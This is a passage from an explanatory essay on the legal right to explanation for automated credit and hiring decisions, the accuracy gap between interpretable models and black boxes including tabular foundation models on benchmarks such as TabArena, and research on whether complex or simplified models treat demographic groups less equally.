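When a lender uses a credit-scoring system, the reasons it gives must relate only to factors the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason for the decision. Without these rules, a lender that refused someone because of her race could give an innocent reason instead. Notices are also meant to help people correct mistakes and qualify for credit in future.

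Even with an interpretable model, the "principal reason" for a decision can be ambiguous. Under the lending formula used earlier, an applicant with one missed payment and debts worth 70% of her income has a 31% risk of default, just above a 30% limit. Compared with someone who has no missed payments or debts, her missed payment adds 0.8 to the total and her debts add 1.4, so debt is the main reason. Compared with an average applicant who has 0.2 missed payments and debts worth 60% of income, her missed payment adds 0.64 and her debts add only 0.2, so the missed payment is the main reason. Both answers follow from the formula, so she would need to know which comparison the lender had made to use the notice properly.

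The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in 2022 that lenders using complex algorithms had the same duty to give accurate reasons as other lenders. It withdrew its guidance on 12 May 2025, but the duty remained in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Applicants can sue to enforce the Act. Duha Ali, in a paper whose abstract appeared on Legal Theory Blog in October 2026, treats such lawsuits as a way to enforce the right to an explanation that international consumer guidelines only recommend.

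The US has no general right to an explanation outside such areas. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission bias audits and notify applicants, which is closer to checking results than to giving reasons. Colorado's SB 26-189, which legislators re-enacted in May 2026, goes further and will require organisations to explain consequential decisions starting on 1 January 2027.

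### Whether people meet the same standard

John Zerilli and colleagues objected in 2019 that critics expect more of algorithms than of people. Human decision-makers often don't know what influenced them, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. Legal systems deal with this through appeals, in which higher courts review decisions without asking what went on in the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of algorithms should resemble the reasons people give each other, and need not describe how the algorithms work internally.

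Supporters of a right to explanation can accept much of this. Vredenburgh opens her paper with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and execute a man without telling him the charge. She would apply the right to opaque bureaucracies as well as to opaque models. Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen take a similar view in *Explanation and agency* (2022). Their "symmetry thesis" holds that there is no special moral reason for a right to explanation when machines decide. They argue that people have a general right to an explanation when they do not understand a choice that significantly affects them. If human officials often fail to meet that standard, that may be a reason to expect more of them.

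The US credit rule applies whether a loan officer or a formula refused the applicant, so it involves no double standard. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, does treat automated decisions differently. One possible justification is that a person can take unexpected facts into account, while a model uses only the inputs its developers chose. Another is that a faulty model can harm everyone who applies to the bank, whereas a prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants she sees.

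Zerilli and colleagues' objection is convincing against anyone who demands a complete account of a model's calculations, though the Court of Justice did not demand one. The objection is much less convincing against a request for the main reasons for a decision, which people routinely expect from judges, employers and banks.

### Explanations that satisfy the law without helping

Górski argues that companies can obey explanation laws without telling people anything they can use, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". A company might disclose only that it used an AI system, or send formulas and weights without connecting them to the applicant's circumstances. Courts in Amsterdam and Austria have accepted the overall weights a system gives its inputs, without requiring reasons specific to the person. But income might account for half of a model's weighting across all applicants while one person's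 refusal depended on her credit history.

The technical tools may not solve this problem. Górski reports that lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP, and that tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the arguments they worked with. This evidence comes from legal professionals rather than refused borrowers, but there is little reason to think most borrowers would find the charts easier. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match the Act's requirements. It leaves out how companies present the results to users, because the law typically requires suitable content and reasonable clarity rather than a particular format. A method could therefore rank highly and still produce an explanation an applicant can't use.

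SmarterArticles describes a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, which found that most of the literature intended to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. *An uninterpretable right* attributes the difficulty to the fact that lawyers expect an explanation to identify causes and justify the result, while most machine-learning models supply only statistical associations. The paper argues that counterfactuals, the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested, do not close this gap.

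Freiesleben and colleagues, who proved that standard explanations can at best reveal an error somewhere near the applicant's case, think the GDPR already supports stronger remedies. They argue that the right to express a point of view should let her submit facts the model did not use, and that the right to an explanation should let her test the model with different inputs and perhaps learn how often equally good models give her different results. This goes further than the Court of Justice has required. They accept that it would burden banks, which would have to train extra models, consider new evidence and perhaps expose commercial secrets. But they argue that if an organisation can't give people the means to contest a decision, it may be wrong to automate that decision at all.

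Górski would replace technical explanations with justifications. A bank would set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument leading from them to its decision. This would give applicants something they could dispute, and it resembles what Zerilli and colleagues recommend. Górski compares a credit score to expert evidence in a trial. A judge may rely on an expert, but she can't justify her ruling merely by citing the expert's conclusion.

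A justification can also misrepresent how a decision was made. If a bank's model refused an applicant because of her postcode, an employee could probably find something else in her file to justify the refusal. A letter citing it would be clear and legally sound but would hide the real reason. CK's case came close to this, since the account she received did not match the assessment the phone company used. A justification therefore needs to be faithful to the model as well as understandable, and the bank can check that much more easily when it can follow the model itself.

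Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, reach a similar conclusion. They think post hoc explanations are of very little value to lawmakers who want transparency, and prefer interpretable models where appropriate. They accept that these models may be less accurate, in medicine for example, and want lawmakers to face that trade-off openly.

### How much accuracy a right may cost

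Vredenburgh holds that a right must protect a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, and do so better than the alternatives. It must also come at a "tolerable cost", meaning one that nobody affected could reasonably reject. She believes that a right to explanation meets these conditions.

The people harmed by a less accurate model may not be the ones who receive the explanation. If a hospital adopts such a model so that it can give reasons, some patients will receive the wrong diagnosis, and they could reasonably ask why other patients' understanding mattered more than their own health. Reasons matter more when an employer fires someone or a court imprisons them, because the decision is itself an exercise of power over that person, who may be able to show that it is wrong. A single trade-off between accuracy and explanation is unlikely to suit all these cases.

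Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right to explanations in their 2025 paper *No right to an explanation*. MINT Research summarises their argument as saying that explanations sometimes serve important purposes, but such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. An audit might protect applicants from discrimination better than thousands of letters explaining decisions, which few applicants could use. But an audit would not tell an applicant whether her file contained a mistake, or what to do before applying again.

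Many decisions may not require a choice between giving reasons and predicting accurately. If an interpretable model predicts as well as a black box, a bank can give applicants the true reasons for its decisions without refusing more applicants who would have repaid.

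## How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

For years, good interpretable models predicted almost as well on tabular data as the black boxes available to most organisations. Tabular foundation models improved rapidly in 2025 and 2026, and they now predict clearly better than interpretable models on standard tests. It is less certain how much of this lead would remain in lending, hiring or medicine, where outcomes are noisier and the people being assessed may differ from those in the training data.

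### Additive models against older black boxes

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model extensively, using 68,500 runs in total, which guards against the unfair comparisons Efron warned about. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data.

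The trade-off between readability and accuracy isn't strict if a GAM matches the best black box on a few datasets, even if the black box wins on all the others. The size of the accuracy gap is more useful to a bank. Selbæk and Hammer measured a gap of 0.017 in AUC, though their GAM had no pairwise terms. The first version of Kruschel and colleagues' study, posted in September 2024, also predates the foundation models that now lead the field.

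### Choosing among interpretable models

An organisation that tries only a weak interpretable model can overestimate how much accuracy it must give up for interpretability. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, with more than 700,000 training runs. Nine of the methods were for regression (predicting a number, such as a price) and seven were for classification (predicting a category, such as default or repayment). Logistic regression, despite its name, is a classification method. Methods that can do both tasks, such as the EBM, count once for each.

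On the 137 regression datasets, EBMs and symbolic regression were consistently the best. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data, using operations such as multiplication and logarithms. Billa and colleagues could also use properties of a dataset, such as its size and how close to linear its patterns were, to predict which of two methods would do better on it. On the 79 classification datasets, no method was consistently the best, and the same properties did not help to predict which would do better. Decisions about loans, jobs and bail are mostly classification problems, so a developer should expect to try several interpretable methods before concluding that they all reduce accuracy.

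Methods that search for the smallest accurate model took significantly longer to train. Billa and colleagues call this extra computing time an "interpretability tax", but it does not make the predictions worse.

The study included no black-box models, so it cannot show how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. Its data were also more complete than most real datasets, because Billa and colleagues deleted columns with more than 30% of their entries missing, and then every row that still had a gap. A gap can be informative, as with the unrecorded heart rates in the pneumonia data.

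### When only the top of the list matters

The size of the gap also depends on the measure. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) trained models for two public services that could help or inspect only a quarter of the cases. One model predicted which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other predicted which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to visit.

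On both tasks, the most accurate black box was less than one percentage point ahead of the most accurate interpretable model. But an assessor who can visit only a quarter of the houses needs the model to be right about the quarter it scores highest. For that quarter, 85% of the black box's choices were above the price threshold, compared with 78% of the best interpretable model's. On the student data, both figures were 77%.

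The best interpretable model for houses also depended on the measure. Logistic regression had the highest overall accuracy, but a decision tree did better among the top quarter. Bell and colleagues tried only linear models and single trees, so a GAM might have narrowed the gap.

They also tested whether people understood the interpretable models better. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in property, and showed each person one black box and one interpretable model. Participants had to predict a model's output for a given student or house, and say which input mattered most to the model overall. On average, they did no better with the interpretable models and found them more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the input at the top was the most important, even when it was not.

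The study's result is a reason to doubt that people will always understand a model quickly if its form is simple. But all the participants, including those given a black box, saw a chart of how important each input was, and they spent about ten minutes on the survey. Guessing an output from such a chart is much easier than finding a fault like the asthma one in the pneumonia models, so the study is weak evidence about what an expert could find with more time.

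### How tabular foundation models work

Developers of ordinary models train a new one for each dataset. Developers of tabular foundation models train a single neural network in advance, usually as follows:

1. A program generates millions of artificial tables. For each one, it draws a random network of causes and effects, uses it to produce columns of data, and picks one column as the target.
2. The neural network receives some rows of a table with their targets and has to predict the targets of the other rows. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the errors across all the tables.
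3. A bank gives the finished network the files of its past borrowers, including whether they repaid, along with a new applicant's file. The network outputs a prediction without any change to its weights.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model. The first stage of its training used 32 million tables (500,000 steps of 64 tables each), and most of the tables were very unlike the data a bank would keep. The finished classifier has about 29 million weights.

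These foundation models are opaque in a new way. An engineer can at least inspect the trees in a boosted ensemble, which were built from the bank's own data. A foundation model has the same weights whether a bank or a hospital uses it, so an engineer couldn't learn from them how it treats borrowers. Its predictions also depend on which past cases the bank supplies, and Cheng and colleagues warn that mislabelled or unrepresentative cases can make those predictions worse without any visible sign.

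### The October 2026 TabArena results

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a public leaderboard for models that predict from tabular data. They kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets they examined from earlier research, rejecting duplicates, unrealistic tasks, tiny datasets and data with other faults. Other researchers can submit models, and the version that Cheng and colleagues printed in October 2026 had 99 entries.

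The table below shows five of them. LightGBM is a widely used program for boosted ensembles. Kumo-Tabular is a foundation model and ran with its default settings. For the other four, the testers tried many settings ("tuned") and combined the predictions of several versions ("ensembled").

| Method | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
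| LightGBM | 1,411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 39% | 22.7% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

Elo is a rating system from chess. Here, two methods predict the same test cases, and the one with the smaller error wins. If a method's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

LightGBM's Elo rating is 156 points above the EBM's, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 71% against the EBM. Kumo-Tabular's is 703 points above the EBM's, which corresponds to 98%. Only differences within one table are meaningful, because the ratings depend on which methods are compared. In *Thinking in Depth* (2026), which compares 37 methods on the same 51 datasets, the same LightGBM entry has 1,483 points.

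Elo counts wins and ignores margins. A model with an AUC of 0.801 on every dataset would always beat one with 0.800, although hardly anyone would notice the difference. Improvability measures the size of the gap. For each dataset, it is

(method's error − best method's error) / method's error

and the leaderboard shows the average. LimiX-2, another foundation model, has a slightly lower Elo than Kumo-Tabular (1,948) but a better improvability of 3.3%, so it wins a little less often but tends to be closer to the best result.

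The best method for each dataset had, on average, 20.6% less error than the EBM and 17.1% less than LightGBM. LightGBM's error was therefore roughly 4% below the EBM's, since (1 − 0.206) / (1 − 0.171) is about 0.96. The same calculation puts Kumo-Tabular's error about 17% below the EBM's. These figures are rough because they come from averages over very different datasets. For example, an EBM with an AUC of 0.80 would rank 20 in every 100 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer the wrong way round. With those reductions in error, LightGBM would get about 19 wrong and Kumo-Tabular about 17.

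The small gap between LightGBM and the EBM fits the earlier research, in which boosted ensembles were usually among the strongest black boxes. The EBM also has a higher rating than the random forest, which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction. Most of the gap between the EBM and the leading models is therefore new. TabPFN v2, a leading foundation model in early 2025, has 1,246 points in the same table, slightly fewer than the EBM, while its successor TabPFN-3.5 has 1,859. Part of that difference arises because TabPFN v2 could not handle the larger datasets, so the leaderboard uses a basic random forest's results for those.

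The EBM's disadvantage is greater in regression than in classification. LightGBM's expected share of wins against it is 89% on the 13 regression datasets and 66% on the 38 classification datasets. Kumo-Tabular's expected share is 97% even in classification, so the type of task makes little difference when the EBM is compared with the newest models.

The EBM entry is also somewhat harder to read than a single EBM because it combines several models. A developer can average the curves of several EBMs that predict a number and still have one additive model, but an average of predicted probabilities is not exactly a sum of curves. A tuned EBM without the ensembling scores 1,220 points.

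### How far the gap applies to decisions about people

A more readable model does not always predict worse, but black boxes can be more accurate on tabular data. Rudin's claim that they offer no extra accuracy is limited to noisy problems like the FICO data, and an average over 51 assorted datasets cannot show whether it is true.

TabArena includes tasks with very different amounts of noise. If a foundation model reduced the error by 34% on half of them and not at all on the rest, the average reduction would be 17%, but a lender whose data resembled the second half would gain nothing by switching. Foundation models may also help less on noisy data because of how they are trained. Cheng and colleagues discard artificial tables in which the target is too hard to predict, and they acknowledge that many real datasets look like the discarded ones and that their model may do worse on them as a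 result.

TabArena also picks its test cases at random, so they closely resemble the training cases. *Beyond IID* (2026) explains when this is appropriate, using fraud as an example. An investigator who wants to find fraud among past transactions can use a random split, because the cases she will check come from the same period as her training data. A bank that wants to stop fraud as it happens has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones, because a random split would lead it to overestimate how well its model will work. Similarly, a model that will be used in new hospitals needs to be tested on hospitals whose patients were all kept out of the training data.

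*Beyond IID* introduces BeyondArena, a set of 142 datasets, some split by time or by group. In June 2026, the three foundation models in its main comparison did best on small datasets and random splits. Tuned older models did better on data split by group and on datasets with more than 100,000 rows. At least one foundation model matched or beat all the older ones on 70% of the datasets, but on the other 30% an older model was clearly better.

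By October, newer foundation models also led BeyondArena, though by less than they led TabArena. Cheng and colleagues' ratings imply that Kumo-Tabular would beat the tuned and ensembled LightGBM on 83% of BeyondArena's datasets, compared with 96% of TabArena's. BeyondArena has no EBM, so the EBM's disadvantage under these harder conditions is unknown. The only interpretable entries are linear models. On the 98 classification datasets, the best linear model would beat the best random forest 48% of the time, but its improvability was worse (31.0% against 27.6%), which suggests that its losses were larger than its wins.

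Benchmarks also leave out any accuracy gained by correcting the data, as Rudin's team did on the manhole project. But an EBM is one of the more complex interpretable models, so a five-item scoring system would probably give up more accuracy. The linear model's result shows how much accuracy can be lost when a model's form is too simple.

An organisation therefore has to measure for itself how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model. It can do this by comparing a good one with a current foundation model on its own data, using test cases from a later period or another branch. A comparison with boosted trees alone may now understate the loss. The new models also mean that Rudin's proposed rule, against using a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well, will apply less often. When the interpretable model performs worse, people will have to decide whether,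 say, three fewer wrongly ranked pairs in 100 are worth more than being able to see how the model works.

### Interpretable models that borrow from foundation models

Several researchers have tried to narrow the gap by using foundation models to build interpretable models. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) try to improve the choice of interaction terms in an EBM. They run a foundation model on the data, use a post hoc method to find which inputs it combines for each case, and count how often each combination appears. They then add the most frequent combinations to an EBM and train it on the real outcomes.

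Jia and colleagues ranked six models from best to worst on small regression datasets, all with fewer than 2,000 rows and 10 columns. An EBM with four of these interactions had an average rank of 2.26, behind the foundation model TabPFN at 1.63 but ahead of XGBoost, an older black-box boosted ensemble, at 3.30. Average ranks, like Elo, do not show how far apart the models were in accuracy. Some of the interactions involved three inputs, which makes them hard to show on a graph.

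This use of post hoc explanation avoids Rudin's main objection. If the method misjudges what the foundation model does, the EBM may get a useless term and predict less well, but a reader can still see exactly how the finished EBM calculates its scores.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes a method that gives each person a separate linear formula. The method first fits one formula, shared by everyone, to a foundation model's predictions. For a new applicant, it then finds the past borrowers whom the foundation model represents most similarly and fits a second formula to the first formula's errors on them. The applicant's score is the sum of the two formulas. In 386 tests on classification data, the method was 1.1 percentage points behind the foundation model TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost, a popular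 boosted ensemble, in 266 of them.

That is a small loss, but the method is only partly interpretable. An applicant could learn that each missed payment added 0.8 to her score, and check the arithmetic. If each one added only 0.3 to her neighbour's score, the difference would come from which past borrowers the foundation model treated as similar to each of them. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not show how her data influenced the selection of those borrowers or the resulting weights. A regulator would also have no single formula to inspect for proxies.

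Other designs make the foundation model itself easier to follow. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) proposes one that bases its predictions explicitly on past cases, much as doctors and lawyers compare a new case with earlier ones. It also describes GAMformer, a 2024 foundation model that outputs the curves of a GAM in one pass, without the usual training on each dataset. The bank would be able to read the curves it used, though it could not follow how the network produced them.

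Many interpretable methods first drop inputs that predict little by themselves, so they may miss two inputs that are useful only together. For instance, two blood measurements might each be uninformative, but patients who are high on one and low on the other are at great risk. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) describes a method that needs no foundation model. It tests pairs of inputs directly and then limits how many patterns the final model may contain. On 40 datasets, its average AUC was within 0.014 of tuned boosted ensembles, and it had 14 to 28 times fewer parts to inspect. EBMs predicted slightly better but were much larger. Sixteen of the datasets were artificial and included to test interactions, so the average may make the method look better than it is.

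### Text and images

These figures don't apply to text or images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a neural network has to construct its own features from a photograph, and people cannot follow the layers that do this. Without those features, an interpretable model has few useful inputs.

Developers can turn text into a crude table with one column per word. Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, used this kind of table to predict Amazon customers' star ratings from the text of their reviews. They took 10,000 reviews in each of four product categories, with equal numbers for each rating from one to five stars, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

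Logistic regression on the word columns averaged about 50.5% accuracy across the four categories. A neural network on the same columns reached 50.8%, so the more complex model was barely more accurate. BERT, a language model that other developers had already trained on large amounts of text and then on product reviews, reached 54.6%. BERT can take account of the words around "good", whereas the word columns lose word order and give "good" the same weight in "very good" as in "not nearly as good as my old one".

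More interpretable models did not always do worse. When Atrey and colleagues gave logistic regression BERT's rating as an extra input, its average accuracy rose to 55.4%, slightly above BERT's own. A reader could then see how much weight BERT's rating had, but not why BERT had chosen it. The simplest method, a fixed list of positive and negative words, was right only 25% to 32% of the time, far less often than logistic regression, though people can follow both. BERT dates from 2018 and is small by current standards, so the four-point gap between it and logistic regression on words alone is probably smaller than the accuracy an interpretable model would give up on text today.

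## Whether complex models treat groups less equally than simple ones

Critics of complex models often conflate the claim that complexity creates bias with the claim that it hides bias. The first implies that a random forest would treat groups less equally than a logistic regression trained on the same data, and the second that people would take longer to notice bias or find its cause. Either could be true without the other. Burgess's parole scores were simple and openly prejudiced, while a neural network might treat two groups equally without anyone understanding how. Research doesn't support a general rule that complexity creates bias. Some complex models widen the gaps between groups, but simplifying a model can also harm a disadvantaged group, and on ordinary tabular data the type of model often makes little difference.

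### Who gained from better mortgage predictions

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied what would happen if US mortgage lenders replaced logistic regression with machine learning. They used records of about 10 million loans made between 2009 and 2013, and compared models that did not have race as an input. A random forest predicted default better than logistic regression. According to their VoxEU summary, about 65% of White and Asian borrowers got a lower risk score from the random forest than from logistic regression, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

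These percentages are the shares of borrowers whose scores improved, regardless of how much. A fall in predicted risk from 2.0% to 1.9% counts as much as a fall from 10% to 5%. The researchers therefore also calculated how lenders would use the scores. Machine learning would have helped disadvantaged groups when lenders decided whom to approve, but its effects on the interest rates that approved borrowers paid would have been unequal. Whether the random forest made lending less equal therefore depends on whether one looks at approvals or interest rates.

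In the credit-card study by Blattner and colleagues, the complex model also had a wider approval gap than the simple one until the researchers audited it. In both studies, the more accurate model helped minority applicants less than it helped others, or left them further behind. Neither study shows why this should happen in general.

### Reconstructing a protected attribute

One possible reason is that a flexible model can infer a borrower's race from other inputs, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. Some inputs, such as postcode, are correlated with race by themselves, but a flexible model can also use combinations of inputs that individually reveal nothing about race.

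Suppose a loan file records whether each borrower has a co-borrower and whether she has a store card, and there are 100 borrowers in each of two groups:

| | Has both | Has neither | Has exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Group B | 10 | 10 | 80 |

If the people with exactly one of the two are evenly split between having a co-borrower and having a store card, half of each group has a co-borrower and half has a store card. Neither fact alone helps predict a borrower's group. But of the 100 people with exactly one, 80 belong to group B. Logistic regression adds a fixed amount for each fact, so it cannot single these people out. A decision tree can identify them with two levels of tests. If group B defaults more often for reasons missing from the file, the tree will learn to assign a higher risk to anyone with exactly one, including the 20 people in group A.

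The other possible reason is that a flexible model can fit the relationship between default and a variable such as income more closely, which can affect racial groups differently. Suppose the true risk of default is 20% for people on low incomes, 8% for those on middle incomes and 2% for those on high incomes, with equal numbers of each. The best-fitting straight line predicts 19%, 10% and 1%. A flexible model that learns the true risks will lower the predicted risk for people on middle incomes and raise it for everybody else. If one group has more people on low incomes and fewer on middle incomes, fewer of its members will gain, even though the model learned only about income.

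Fuster and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart. They started with a logistic regression that did not use race, added race to it, and then replaced it with a random forest that also used race. If the forest's advantage came mainly from reconstructing race, adding race to the logistic regression should have produced most of the improvement. It produced less than 10% of it on each of three measures of predictive performance. Reversing the order of the steps changed the figures but not the conclusion.

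This is good evidence that most of the extra accuracy came from flexibility. It is weaker evidence that flexibility also caused the unequal effects, because a pattern that adds little to overall accuracy could still change the scores of many Black and Hispanic borrowers. If flexibility is the main cause, removing hidden proxies will not reduce the gap much, because the combinations of income, credit score and loan size do predict default.

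Some of the inequality may come from the data, whichever model the lender uses. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used credit scores predict default less reliably for historically under-served groups, and that this difference contributes substantially to unequal outcomes in lending. A more flexible model can make better use of a borrower's file but can't make up for missing credit history.

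### Larger networks and misleading cues

In image recognition, researchers can test the effect of complexity more directly by training the same kind of network in different sizes. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) did this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The networks were trained to identify whether each person had blond hair. Because the collection had many more blond women than blond men, a network could often predict the answer correctly from the person's sex. Sex was therefore a spurious cue, one that is correlated with the answer but does not determine it.

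The researchers gave rare groups extra weight during training, so that blond men as a group counted as much as any other. They then measured the error rate for each network's worst group. It was 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for networks large enough to fit every training photograph, although these larger networks had a lower average error across all photographs. In a second test, models had to tell land birds from water birds in images where the background usually indicated the answer. The worst group's error rate was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models that fitted the training data perfectly.

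Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that large networks can memorise exceptions. A small network that predicts hair colour from sex will get the blond men wrong. Because their photographs are given extra weight, these mistakes add a lot to the training loss, so the network has to learn what blond hair looks like. A large network can keep predicting from sex and memorise the few blond men in the training data. Its training error will be zero, but what it has memorised won't help it recognise a blond man it has never seen.

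They tested this on 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of which fitted the spurious cue. The best small model had an error of 28.5% on its worst group, and very large models had about 55%. But when half the examples contradicted the cue, large models did better than all the small ones. Large models also stopped doing worse when the cue was weak enough compared with the information that determined the answer.

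In later experiments, reported in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that larger networks did no worse on the worst group than smaller ones, and sometimes did better. They left out the extra weights, since developers often don't know which group each example belongs to. On the bird photographs, a pretrained network with 152 layers had about 18% less error on its worst group than one with 18 layers. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Sagawa and colleagues had also found that, without extra weights, networks of every size did badly on the worst group, so the larger ones were not being compared with a good small model.

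LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, offer a way to reconcile more of these findings. They fine-tuned pretrained models with between 3.4 million and 101 million weights, and balanced the training data by the answer the model had to predict, for example by using as many blond people as non-blond. A developer can do this without knowing anyone's sex. With suitable balancing, larger models usually did better on the worst group, by up to 40 percentage points. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, extra size made no difference or made results for that group worse.

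The best method also depended on the data. Discarding photographs of non-blond people helped on the celebrity data because it kept every photograph of the rare group, blond men, but discarding photographs of land birds did harm because it removed some of the few taken over water. These training choices affected the worst-performing group as much as model size did.

The problem remains in newer and larger models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, a July 2026 paper, tested models on pictures of cars in which the background and a nearby object could each suggest the right or wrong type of car. Larger models improved least when both cues were wrong. The correlation between model size and accuracy was only 0.16 for those pictures, compared with 0.52 when both cues were right.

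Even the smallest of these image models is a black box. While the experiments show what extra capacity does to a neural network, they can't show how a bank's network would compare with a scoring system or a GAM.

### How simplifying a model can create inequity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simplicity itself can harm disadvantaged groups when a rule simplifies by treating different people as if they were the same. A short decision tree does this by giving everyone who reaches the same leaf the same score, and so does a model that ignores some inputs.

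Suppose a bank can make 100 loans and has 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. In both groups, people with a steady work record repay with probability 0.9 and everyone else with probability 0.5. Because group B is disadvantaged, only 20 of its applicants have a steady record, compared with 80 in group A.

If the bank knows each person's work record, knowing their group adds nothing. But if it drops the work record to keep its model simple, everyone gets the overall average, 0.70, and the 20 strong applicants in group B can no longer show that they are good risks. The bank then has a reason to use group membership, because the average is 0.82 in group A (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) and 0.58 in group B. A bank that cared only about repayment would lend to everyone in group A, including its 20 weak applicants, and to nobody in group B.

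| How the bank chooses 100 borrowers | Loans to A | Loans to B | Expected repayments |
|---|---|---|---|
| By work record | 80 | 20 | 90 |
| At random, since all scores are equal | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| By group alone | 100 | 0 | 82 |
| B's 20 strong applicants first, then at random | 44 | 56 | 72 |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove two general results. The first is about what they call simple rules, which sort people into categories by fixing some inputs and ignoring the rest, and give each person the category's average. For every simple rule, some more complex rule does at least as well at every approval rate, both in the average quality of the people approved and in the share from the disadvantaged group. At some approval rate, it does strictly better on both. The table's last row is an example, with more repayments and more loans to group B than the random draw.

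Kleinberg and Mullainathan also show that whenever a rule ignores group membership and averages together people of different quality, adding group membership makes its selections more accurate but reduces the disadvantaged group's share. This is true even though group membership would be irrelevant if the decision-maker had all the other facts. They compare such averaging to stereotyping. They also cite a field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr on "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew significantly after the policies took effect, possibly because employers who could no longer see criminal records used race to guess whether applicants had one.

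Under the theorem, the most accurate model may still not be the most equal. In the example, choosing by work record gives group B only 20 loans, compared with 50 from the random draw. The rule that beats the random draw on both counts has to treat group B's strong applicants differently from equally strong applicants in group A. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow this because groups may differ in something an institution may lawfully consider, such as growing up in a deprived area. A US lender could not normally do the same with race, so the law may forbid the improvement they prove possible.

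The proof also assumes that the full set of inputs determines each person's quality and that group membership adds nothing further. In practice, the data may record some groups less accurately, and the target may be faulty. The proof does not cover every interpretable model either. For example, it does not cover a GAM that keeps all the inputs, because that model gives each person a sum of curves instead of the average for a category. The result is strongest as an argument against very small trees and rule lists, especially if they leave out inputs that would identify strong applicants from a disadvantaged group.

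Even with the right inputs, a model may be too restricted to learn a pattern that only a small group needs. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that limits on a class of models can set a minimum error for one group. If developers then require equal error rates, they can achieve them only by making predictions worse for everyone else. A richer class of models could lower that minimum. A single formula based on HbA1c, the diabetes measure that differs between ethnic groups, is a likely example of a model that is too restricted.

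### What compressed networks lose

Companies often shrink neural networks to make them run faster or fit on a phone. Pruning, a common method, removes most of a network's weights. Because the small model is made from the large one, comparing the two can test whether simpler models are fairer.

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker et al., 2020) reports that removing 95% of an image classifier's weights lowered its accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. A company that checked only overall accuracy could miss that the additional errors fell unevenly on under-represented groups. The false positive rate rose by about 13% overall, but by 3% in one subgroup and 102% in another, where it went from 1.1% to about 2.3%.

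*Prune Responsibly* (2020) found the same tendency across different networks, datasets and pruning methods. As networks shrank, their accuracy fell most on categories that were rare in the data or hard to learn, probably because a network with less capacity keeps the patterns that apply to the most examples. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, a 2023 follow-up, proposes criteria for identifying individual images on which a pruned network is likely to make biased predictions, so that developers can check them.

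Pruning, which shrinks a network by removing weights, can make it treat groups less equally. It doesn't make the network interpretable, because even with 5% of its weights left, a network is far too complicated for anyone to follow. A company that pruned a network would gain only speed, and the network would become less accurate for some groups.

### Comparisons on tabular data

On tabular data, recent comparisons have found fairly small differences between types of model. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of models that predict patients' health risks, removed 15 sensitive attributes from the inputs of a logistic regression, a boosted ensemble and a small neural network. Disparities between groups still arose, including in the logistic regression, because other inputs acted as proxies for them.

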